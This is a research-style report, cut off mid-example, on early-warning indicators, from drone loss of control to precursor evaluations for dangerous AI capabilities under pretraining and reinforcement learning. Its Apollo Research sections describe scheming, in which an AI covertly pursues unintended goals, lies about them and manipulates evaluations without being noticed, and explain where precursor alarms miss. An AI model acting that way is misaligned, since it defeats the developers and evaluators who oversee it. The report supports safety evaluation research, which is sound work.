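The indicators have worked better in drones. A drone's controller constantly corrects small deviations, and if damage makes these corrections less effective, the motors can oscillate until the drone crashes or shoots upwards. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues cut pieces from propeller blades and measured the autocorrelation of rotor speeds over 247 flights. Autocorrelation was higher in the damaged drone than in the undamaged one in 59% of comparisons at 10% blade damage and in 76% at 15%. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding flight.

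Drones suit the method because an engineer can record rotor speeds hundreds of times a second and compare them with those of the same drone when it was working normally. The indicator still depends on what the drone is doing. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports later flights in which a 14.5% loss of thrust in one rotor left the autocorrelation unchanged while the drone hovered, but raised it when the drone flew a figure of eight. A 21.5% loss was detectable even during hovering. Of the five figure-of-eight flights with that larger loss, three ended in a crash, and the drone repeatedly climbed out of control in the other two.

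In the 2025 flights, the driver was always blade damage, but its location varied. Damage to a rear rotor raised autocorrelation more than the same damage to a front one, probably because the battery sits at the back and the rear rotors work harder. Rear damage may bring the drone closer to losing control, or it may give a stronger warning at the same distance from losing control. Telling these apart would require a separate damage limit for each rotor.

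A warning system tuned on one cause of failure has also detected another. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, tuned a forecaster on a drone that lost control while spinning rapidly. They then applied it to two other drones that had shot upwards, one because its frame vibrated and the other because wind gusts upset a controller already affected by noisy sensors. The forecaster detected all eight failures. It raised no alarm on 12 of 13 normal flights by one drone, but raised a false alarm on the only normal flight by the other.

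The forecaster transferred only partly to the new drones. The researchers supplied normal flight data from each one and, for one of them, changed the windows used to calculate autocorrelation. The average error in estimates of the time left before failure grew from 0.17 seconds on the original drone to 0.72 and 3.14 seconds on the others. The warnings also came late, no more than 0.9 seconds before failure in the main tests. The forecaster looked for autocorrelation between 0.9 and 1, a range that a system should reach near the loss of stability whatever the driver. In yeast, the difference between drivers mattered most farther from collapse, where this test provides little information.

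None of these studies repeats the 2015 comparison. Doing so would require pushing one system to the same kind of transition with two different drivers and comparing the indicators at equal resilience. A simulation by van Beers and colleagues meets some of these requirements. A controller balanced a pole on a moving cart while the researchers either strengthened the force that topples the pole or made the cart lighter. Both changes started from the same normal settings, and the researchers ran 100 simulations at each setting.

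| Driver | Autocorrelation at normal settings | Last setting before widespread failure | Autocorrelation there | Runs that failed at the next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger toppling force | 0.74 | 2.5 times normal | 0.83 | 98% |
| Lighter cart | 0.71 | One tenth of normal mass | 0.79 | 100% |

The rises are almost equal, at 0.09 and 0.08, but the steps between settings are too coarse to show whether the two final readings are equally close to failure. The baselines differ because the cart started 10 centimetres off centre in the runs with a stronger force. The kind of transition may also differ, because with the lightest cart the controller kept the pole upright when its measurements were exact and let it fall only when they contained noise. The largest push from which the pole could recover at each setting would provide a common scale, as the distance between the two equilibria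 did for yeast.

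## Precursor evaluations in AI and what the yeast result can say about them

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, also use one measurement to warn of another. They want to know whether a model is close to being able to help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or deceive the people who oversee it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such abilities among those evaluators need to test, but describes the science of these tests as "not fully mature".

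A precursor evaluation tests an easier or component ability and is meant to give warning before the dangerous capability appears. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, argue that early notice gives researchers time to assess a risk and prepare safeguards. They found that developers often disclose a model's capabilities only when they release it, which leaves little time for either. Evaluators also have an ethical reason to test indirectly, because they cannot ask people to carry out some dangerous tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends safe stand-in tasks for such cases, but warns that performance on them does not always predict what people do in real situations.

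### Components, easier versions and correlates

Some precursors are components of the dangerous capability. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) summarises a paper that Pistillo and Stix wrote at the organisation, which tests AI models for deception. They define a precursory capability as a "but for" skill, meaning one without which the model could not perform the dangerous action. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault has to be able to pick the lock, which takes skill with tools and good hand-eye coordination, and before that has to be able to see or feel the vault. They took the idea from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to describe how accidents could unfold.

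Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead towards a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without safeguards. They illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the outermost zone, the system can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Further in, it can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone discovers them. Closer to the red line, it can lie about those goals, and in the last zone it can manipulate evaluations without anyone noticing.

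It is hard to establish that a skill is necessary. Pistillo and Stix report that Anthropic lists eight precursors to autonomous behaviour, OpenAI seven and Google DeepMind two. Pistillo (2025) proposes a shared standard in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, but acknowledges the objection that any such list would be inaccurate and incomplete because researchers do not understand capabilities well enough.

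In small models, researchers can test a component's role directly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence. The jump coincided with changes in the models' attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next prediction. Copying the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the later performance. Apollo's list for scheming is based on reasoning about what scheming requires, without a comparable experiment to support it.

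Other precursors are easier versions of the target task. For example, an evaluator might add hints and treat success with hints as a sign that success without them is near. An easier version shares many of the target task's demands, but the hint may supply the step that makes the full task hard.

A precursor can also be a statistical correlate, a score that rises with the target across many models even if the target does not depend on it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used such scores to predict the results of 38 models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Predictions from a general score, computed from the models' other benchmark results, had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points. The error was 8.0 points for a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and 10.2 points for the amount of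 computation used in pretraining alone, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

How dependable a correlate is depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension accounts for about half the variation in benchmark results, and offers two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all the tests. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. If the contingent explanation is right, a correlate can fail as soon as a developer trains one ability and neglects the rest. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a weaker second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at operating computers but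 less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks from different categories, but cautions that such figures depend on the range of models included. Suppose that two test scores each equal general ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 4 across a wide range of models, the scores correlate at 0.8. If the models are similar and that variance is only 1, the scores correlate at 0.5. A developer comparing its newest model with the previous one is closer to the second case.

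### Apollo's test of its own precursors

Apollo Research built precursor tests for scheming in May 2024 and published tests of scheming itself that December. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, its research note from July 2025, examines how well results on the earlier tests predicted results on the later ones.

The precursor tests covered two components. In a test of self-reasoning, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter blocked, so it had to notice the filter and remove the word from the filter's list. In a test of reasoning about other people's knowledge, it had to order supplies for a gender-reveal party without revealing the baby's sex to the user. In the scheming tests, the model had a goal that conflicted with those of its developers or users, and Apollo recorded whether it resorted to deception or subversion. Every test had easy, medium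 and hard versions, with fewer hints at each level. Apollo ran each one 100 times on each of 22 models.

Precursor scores correlated with a published index of general capability at 0.82, and scheming scores at 0.41. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.60 to 0.92 and −0.01 to 0.71 if the 22 models are treated as independent, though models from the same developer are not really independent. The true gap could therefore be small. If these estimates are accurate, general capability links the two sets of tests only weakly. If nothing else linked them, precursor and scheming scores would correlate at about 0.34 (0.82 × 0.41), and precursor scores would account for only about 11% of the variation in scheming scores.

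Apollo found that the precursors predicted scheming scores poorly. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Apollo also looked for pairs of thresholds that could work as an alarm, where no model below the precursor threshold would exceed the scheming threshold. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high (0.85, for example) that the claim was almost trivially true. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

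Apollo attributes part of the failure to the design of the hard precursor tests, many of which depended on a single unexpected insight. Without a hint, even very capable models often failed to check whether something was altering their output, and scored zero. A test cannot rank models if most of them score zero. Models also did not generally score higher on the hard precursor tests than on the hard scheming tasks, although a component should be easier than the task that requires it. The precursor tests therefore seem to have required something that the scheming tasks did not.

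The scheming tests had their own problem because they measured ability and inclination together. A model that could deceive its developers in 80% of attempts, but tried in only half the runs, would score 40%. If further training made it try in only 5% of runs, its score would drop to 4% even though its ability hadn't changed. A test of a component ability would not predict that drop, even if it measured the ability perfectly.

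Apollo warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small set of tests and an analysis less rigorous than a published paper. It recommends measuring the dangerous capability directly wherever possible. The analysis did not separate the models by training method, so it cannot show whether a change of method weakened the predictions. It also compared different models instead of following any one model through training, so it cannot show whether a precursor would rise before scheming ability within a single training run.

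### Two ways of training as two drivers

A developer can improve a model with more computation in pretraining or with later reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for successful outputs. RL can target a narrow kind of task, such as finding flaws in software. In the comparison with yeast, these two methods are the two drivers.

| Yeast experiments | Language models |
|---|---|
| Driver: heavier dilution or less sucrose | Driver: more pretraining compute or targeted RL |
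| Indicator: CV or autocorrelation time | Indicator: score on a precursor evaluation |
| Quantity of interest: resilience | Quantity of interest: the dangerous capability |
| Fair comparison: indicators at equal resilience | Fair comparison: precursor scores at equal dangerous capability |

Dai and colleagues found that a given rise in CV corresponded to a greater loss of resilience when sucrose fell than when dilution rose. The AI equivalent would be the same precursor score corresponding to a stronger dangerous capability after targeted RL than after more pretraining.

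The last row of the table matters because the drivers in AI, like dilution and sucrose in yeast, have different units. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) measured, in multiples of pretraining compute, how far ahead researchers could forecast sudden gains on several benchmarks. The limit was 4.3-fold for a broad set of exam questions and 1.9-fold for common-sense questions. These multiples have no obvious equivalent for a model that improves through RL.

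The two AI drivers also usually act in sequence, because RL starts from a pretrained model. In this respect, a closer parallel is a population that starts to decline from one cause and continues to decline from another.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers have not established that dangerous capabilities appear through a fold bifurcation. Some sudden jumps during training may involve bifurcations of some kind. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) reports that researchers have linked jumps in certain models to bifurcations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that future research could model reinforcement learning for reasoning as a bifurcation.

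A sudden gain can also have an explanation that doesn't require a stable state to weaken and disappear. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on sums longer than any in their training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Once models were large enough for any to succeed, the share of successes grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump if one model landed in the failing group and the next size up landed in the successful one.

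Precursor evaluations do not measure a recovery rate or a basin of attraction either. An evaluator gives tasks to a fixed model and counts successes, but does not disturb the model and time its recovery. Nor do these evaluations have an agreed equivalent of the distance r between two equilibria. The variation between repeated attempts cannot substitute for a recovery rate, because it grows as a weak model improves, whether or not a transition is near. If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at a success rate of 10% and 0.25 at 50%.

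Precursor scores do not measure critical slowing down. The yeast indicators had to rise eventually as the fold approached, whichever the driver, but no comparable result shows that a precursor score must rise before a dangerous capability does. The yeast experiments therefore cannot be used to predict whether RL will weaken a precursor's warning, or by how much.

### What carries over

The yeast result does carry over to AI evaluations as a point about inference. A proxy validated along one path may relate differently to its target along another, even without a bifurcation. Suppose that a cyberattack requires a model to find a flaw and then exploit it, that success at the two steps is independent, and that the developer tests only the first step.

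| Training | Finds the flaw | Exploits it once found | Completes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Broad training that improves both skills | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Targeted training on exploitation | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Targeted training on finding flaws | 60% | 40% | 24% |

If the developer considers a 36% success rate dangerous and has seen results only from broad training, it might set the alarm at a precursor score of 60%. Targeted training on exploitation would then bring the model to the dangerous level without raising the precursor score. Training on finding flaws would set off the alarm while the model was still below that level.

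A precursor offers some protection if it is a necessary component of the attack. The model cannot complete the attack more often than it finds the flaw, so an alarm set at 36% on the precursor would never miss, regardless of training. But the starting model already sets off that alarm. The guarantee also holds only if the test measures the component as the attack uses it, and Apollo's hard tests apparently did not meet this condition. A precursor that is only statistically correlated with the attack offers no such guarantee at any threshold.

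*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows the problem in real but very small language models. The target was induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The precursor was a component that attends to the previous word. Across 30 models with the same settings but different random starting points, the component appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the training run. The models acquired induction in almost exactly the same order as they had acquired the component.

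Howe then changed what training rewarded. In the original artificial language, the component was useful mainly for repeated sequences, and it never reached the alarm threshold in ten runs without repetition, where induction could not develop. In a new language, attending to the previous word also helped with ordinary prediction, and the component crossed the threshold in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked induction. An alarm that also required early signs of the behaviour itself gave no false alarms in either language.

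The amount of warning also varied with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, made the gap between precursor and induction 2.27 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a similar fraction of the time to induction, with a median of 84%. This relative scale made different training runs comparable, much as resilience did for the yeast drivers. An observer learns the time to induction only afterwards, though, so a forecast based on this fraction assumes that it will hold in the next run. Howe confirmed that it held in five new runs at a learning rate not used before. All the runs trained models to predict text, and none used RL.

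## How pretraining and reinforcement learning change measured abilities

To test whether a precursor still gives a warning after training switches from pretraining to RL, researchers need many models with different amounts of each, all tested on the same tasks. Training that many large language models is too expensive, and the text they learn from is too varied to control. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead, because small models can learn to play it and a computer can check every move.

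### A chess experiment with both kinds of training

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess. They then trained the models on worked examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Each example was a puzzle followed by several possible continuations and the best of them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), a model tried each puzzle eight times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

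The RL experiments used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Shen and colleagues started RL from models pretrained on different numbers of games, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They tested the models on separate puzzles, grouped by difficulty. To keep the test fair, they removed every pretraining game that reached a puzzle's starting position.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts moves in human games it has not seen. It can be treated here as a precursor of performance after reinforcement learning (RL), since models with a lower loss solved more puzzles after RL. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the absolute rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at a low level of RL compute and 0.99 at a high one. A curve based on the loss explained 70% of the variation in scores before RL and 98% at a high level of RL compute.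 Part of this better fit may come from the method, because the later scores are points on a line fitted to each run, which smooths out noise, while the score before RL is a single measurement.

Each tenfold increase in RL compute also tended to raise scores more for models that had seen more games in pretraining. A formula combining the two effects predicted the scores of runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 2 percentage points. When the researchers left out every run of the largest models, the error for those runs was 5 points.

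These results suggest that a precursor measured in pretraining can still predict performance after RL. The pretraining loss, which measures how well models imitate human players, still ranked them almost correctly on puzzles after RL. However, Shen and colleagues varied only the amount of RL. Every run used the same kind of puzzle and the same reward, so the experiment does not test what happens when developers use RL to train different skills. The loss is also measured only once, at the end of pretraining, so a developer who relied on it alone would know roughly how well a model could respond to RL, but not how much RL had already improved it.

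### Success in one attempt and in sixteen

Shen and colleagues scored the models in two ways. Pass@1 is the share of puzzles that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share that it solves at least once in 16 attempts. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p at each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a puzzle, averaged over all the puzzles. Rare successes count for much more when k is large. A puzzle that the model solves on 5% of attempts counts as 0.05 in the pass@1 average but 0.56 in the pass@16 average.

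Pass@16 is a plausible precursor of pass@1 because a model usually solves a problem occasionally before it solves it reliably. In the chess experiment, the relation between the two depended on the training method. More pretraining raised both. RL raised pass@1 in every run, but in the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Of the four model sizes, only the 20-million-parameter models showed a sharp early rise in pass@16 under RL.

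Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@16 scores. In an invented example, half of the test problems are easy and half are hard.

| Model | Success per attempt on easy problems | Success per attempt on hard problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 78% |
| After more pretraining | 70% | 14% | 42% | 96% |
| After RL | 80% | 4% | 42% | 74% |

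A developer who considers a pass@1 of 42% dangerous and has seen results only from pretraining might set an alarm at a pass@16 of 90%. Under RL, the model would reach a pass@1 of 42% without setting off the alarm, because its pass@16 would have fallen.

The probabilities that the chess models gave to individual moves help explain why pass@16 stayed flat. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. This barely affects pass@16, because the model was already likely to solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which raises pass@16, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely, which lowers it.

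Shen and colleagues also tested whether their findings held for mathematics. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from mathematical text, and saved 14 versions along the way. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with a lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with longer pretraining improved faster.

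This check covers only pass@1, so it does not show whether pass@16 also stays flat in mathematics. It also cannot separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more data, because all 14 versions come from one pretraining run in which the loss fell as the amount of data grew.

### Sharpening or discovery

Researchers disagree about whether RL only sharpens abilities that a model already has or can also create new ones. If RL only makes rare successes more frequent, an evaluator who gives a model enough attempts before RL can find and warn about every ability that RL could later make reliable.

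Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning (RL) sharpens abilities a model already has. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before RL than after it. In another run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

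With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes on grade-school mathematics. The original model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that the original model would have been quite likely to write the RL model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems.

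Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case in which RL seemed to create an ability. They invented a programming language based on the puzzle game Manufactoria, so that no model could have learned it in pretraining. The task was to write programs that detect a given sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, but after RL it solved them all.

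Ordinary RL failed on this task because a model that never succeeds never earns a reward to learn from. Sun and colleagues first rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed, then switched to an all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps before it jumped to nearly 100%.

Zero successes in 12,800 attempts are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%, so RL may have amplified an extremely rare ability rather than created a new one. An evaluator looking for a warning would have recorded zero successes in either case.

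Later studies support both sides. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied RL to a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of its pretraining. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. When they applied RL directly to the pretrained model, it raised both. They conclude that the fine-tuning narrows the range of solutions a model tries. This would fit the chess results, where fine-tuning always came before RL. But Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments, and it still lowered the models' success rate when they were given many attempts. The drop sometimes appeared only after hundreds of attempts, so a test with 32 could miss it.

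Some of the reported changes are small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, the drop in pass@64 would equal about one problem.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a smaller model's pass@1 on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, because the model could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. The share of problems it did not solve in 256 attempts fell from 5.5% to 3.1%, which could mean either that it gained new abilities or that very rare successes became less rare.

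An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through RL. Some that the model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, a growing number of others stopped being solvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests an explanation consistent with the chess results. RL helps on easy problems, where the model already tends towards the right answer, but on borderline problems, training on a limited sample of attempts can make the model settle on a wrong answer.

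RL therefore seems to do both, in proportions that depend on the difficulty of the problems, the reward and the earlier training. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. A high pass@k before RL is evidence that RL could make the model reliable on those problems, but a model with a low pass@k may still learn to solve them.

### What a plateau does to a warning

An alarm based on the success rate gives little notice if that rate stays near zero and then jumps. In the Manufactoria experiment, an evaluator who tested the model 100 and 400 steps into the plateau would have found a success rate below 1% both times, but by step 450 of the plateau, the jump was about to begin.

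Small tests make the problem worse. If the success rate during a plateau is 0.1%, an evaluator who tries each of 100 problems once has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. RL involves far more attempts. Sun and colleagues used 48 problems with 16 attempts each at every step, or about 346,000 attempts over 450 steps. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 350 of these would succeed, so a model can learn from successes too rare for an evaluator to notice.

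A plateau can also hide steady progress. Suppose the odds of success start at 1 in 10,000 and double every 50 steps. The success rate then takes about 330 steps to reach 1% and about 330 more to reach 50%. On an ordinary graph, the rate looks flat and then shoots up, but the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line from the start. An evaluator who sampled enough attempts could detect that rise early. It is unclear whether success in the Manufactoria experiment grew this way.

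Partial credit gives an earlier signal but can cause false alarms. On the colour-sequence problems, the share of test cases passed rose before the model wrote many fully correct programs. On PREPEND, a harder set of Manufactoria problems, the share rose modestly and then levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. Partial credit also poorly predicted when full successes would appear. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only partial success on the colour-sequence problems, the score levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no full successes.

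### Smooth curves for average success

Other RL runs have been much more predictable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL, mainly for mathematics. They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the model approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

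A model's average success can rise smoothly even if it masters each problem suddenly, as long as it masters different problems at different times. Khatri and colleagues fitted their smooth curves to average success on 1,000 problems, and they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the curves fitted better without them. Sun and colleagues warn that a large, mixed test can hide what happens on its few hardest problems.

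The curve predicts a score from its earlier values, so it is of little use while the score is still near zero. The curve also depends on how the developer carries out RL. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, an increase much larger than the 0.02 margin between repeated runs. Estimating the ceiling also requires a long run. Shen and colleagues could estimate it only for their 20-million-parameter chess models, because they had not run RL on the larger ones long enough for the scores to level off.

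Khatri and colleagues took their 1,000 test problems from the same collection as the training problems. When the model learned from fewer problems at each step, its success rate on these test problems kept rising while its scores on other tests stagnated. A precursor too similar to the training tasks could therefore keep rising after the broader ability had stopped improving. Khatri and colleagues left RL for agents, which act over many steps, to future work, although a capability such as breaking into a computer network depends on this kind of extended action.

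### Correlations between benchmarks

Some precursors depend on correlations across models, which targeted RL could also weaken. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether benchmark scores have become less correlated over time. It uses a method from research on human intelligence to find the first factor, the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first factor explains 100% of the variation if scores on four tests are perfectly correlated, and about 25% in a large sample if they are unrelated.

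Krakauer applied this method to tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation between tests | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

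The last period includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its four models are too few to show whether training for reasoning separated abilities that used to improve together, though the fall to 64% would fit with that. With four models and four tests, the first factor would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were random. Krakauer could not test this group for statistical significance, and found no significant second factor in any group large enough to test. Nor is 64% unusually low, since a 2024 analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, put the general factor at about 66%.

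An earlier decline is better supported. When Krakauer added a test of graduate-level science questions, the first factor fell from 92% in the period to March 2024 to 77% in April to September 2024, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this decline to developers beginning to specialise. The reasoning models of the last period cannot have caused it, because they came later.

A simpler cause of the decline could also be that models' scores differ less as they approach the maximum on a test, so random differences account for more of the remaining variation. Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4, both released between March 2023 and March 2024, scored 0 and 58 on Krakauer's scale of general ability, which runs from 0 to 100. In the last period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100.

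This effect could be large enough to explain the decline without any change in how abilities are related. If each score is again general ability plus independent noise, an average correlation of 0.90 means that the variance of general ability is nine times that of the noise. If the standard deviation of general ability shrinks to a third of its original value while the noise stays the same, the two variances become equal. The correlation then falls to 0.5 and the first factor's share of the variance to 62.5%, close to the observed 64%.

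Krakauer also removed the first factor from the scores on five tests. The remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between abilities. However, removing an equally weighted average from five equally variable scores automatically produces an average correlation of −0.25, so the removal itself probably explains most of this result.

Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rose and fell together, as did scores on school mathematics and programming. These pairs could reflect different kinds of ability, or they could arise because the first pair is harder and scores on the second pair levelled off sooner.

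Benchmarks still agree fairly well in a broader comparison. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. For pairs in different categories, it reports 0.79 in its methods section but 0.68 in its summary. Rank correlations depend only on the order of the models, so they are less distorted when scores bunch near the maximum, but noise can still reorder models with almost equal scores. The median pools models trained with different methods, so it does not show whether RL has weakened the correlations between benchmarks.

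Epoch AI found a second dimension in benchmark scores, on which Claude models stood out, but it is only borderline significant. Epoch AI suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised RL tasks might be stronger evidence that they have to train abilities separately, but adds that RL on one task may still improve others. Neither Krakauer's data nor Epoch AI's can settle this, because neither dataset compares models that differ only in their RL.

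### Which precursors hold up under targeted RL

Bansal and colleagues more directly compared the same models before and after RL on mathematics. In one early version of the model, pass@1 on grade-school problems rose from about 2% to 18%, while scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics were essentially unchanged across the models. A developer relying on those general scores for early warning would have missed the improvement in mathematics. This is strong evidence against using general measures of ability to track the effect of targeted RL, although it comes from one small model and one subject.

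General measures are more useful before RL, when they can indicate which models will respond well to it, as pretraining loss did in chess. They can still miss differences in what a model was trained on. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining, RL produced much larger gains on competition problems. Quadrupling the model's size raised its scores before RL but did not increase the gains from RL.

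Rare successes on the target task are a more specific sign. In the same experiments, models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it. If a model occasionally completes a dangerous task before RL, a developer should therefore expect that RL could make the model do so reliably. Waiting for pass@k to rise further during RL would be a mistake, because pass@1 can rise even when pass@k does not.

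The evidence on component abilities is mixed. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, on tasks that each required a single skill, such as handling a rotating box or a moving one. After RL, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems on several new combinations of skills, where it had almost always failed before. It still almost always failed on problems that required a new idea, such as finding the special conditions under which a ball repeats its path exactly. An alarm based on the single skills would have correctly signaled the improvement on combined skills but falsely signaled one on problems that required a new idea.

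Training on easier tasks helps only if they require the same method as the target task. Sun and colleagues trained the model on one of two easier sets of problems, which were about equally difficult, before training it on the Manufactoria colour-sequence problems. One set required the model to recognise colour patterns, and the other to read colours as binary digits and compare numbers. The model nearly mastered the colour-sequence problems after practising with patterns, but remained poor at them after practising with numbers.

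## Testing and using a precursor when training methods change

The RL experiments show how different scores change, but none measured how often an alarm threshold failed. Researchers could measure this by following the yeast design, changing one driver at a time from a common starting point and comparing precursor scores at equal levels of the target ability.

### A test across training methods

The target should be harmless, so that researchers can measure it directly in every run. Writing programs in an invented language, as in the Manufactoria experiments, would suit, because a computer can check each program and the researchers control every example the model sees. The precursor could be predicting what a finished program does. The test would have seven steps:

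1. Pretrain a small model on general text that includes a few programs in the language, and save it as the common starting point.
2. In one group of runs, raise the target by pretraining alone, with more text and more programs.
3. In another group, raise it by targeted RL alone, rewarding correct programs. RL needs a model that can already write, so "alone" means without further pretraining.
4. In another, continue pretraining for a while and then apply the same RL.
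5. Add control runs meant to keep the target from developing, for example with text that explains the language but contains no complete programs.
6. Test every saved version for both abilities, and plot the precursor against the target.
7. Choose an alarm threshold from the pretraining and control runs only. Then apply it unchanged to the other runs and count the misses, false alarms and lead time.

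Each group needs many runs with different random starting values. Baherwani and colleagues found that models that differ only in their starting values can gain the same ability at different points in training. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 runs without a miss.

A useful precursor must give early notice as well as correlate highly with its target. In Howe's experiments on induction, an alarm based on training loss ranked the runs as accurately as the mechanistic precursor did, but its median notice was 50 training steps, compared with 975 for the precursor, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived. Howe also recommends at least five control runs in the data used to choose a threshold and at least five in the data used to test it. Lead time needs a unit that suits both training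 methods, such as days or cost.

### An invented example

Suppose the target counts as present once the model writes 20% of the programs correctly. The invented results below show the precursor score, out of 100, followed by the success rate on the target.

| Run | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 30, 1% | 46, 3% | 62, 9% | 71, 22% | 78, 35% |
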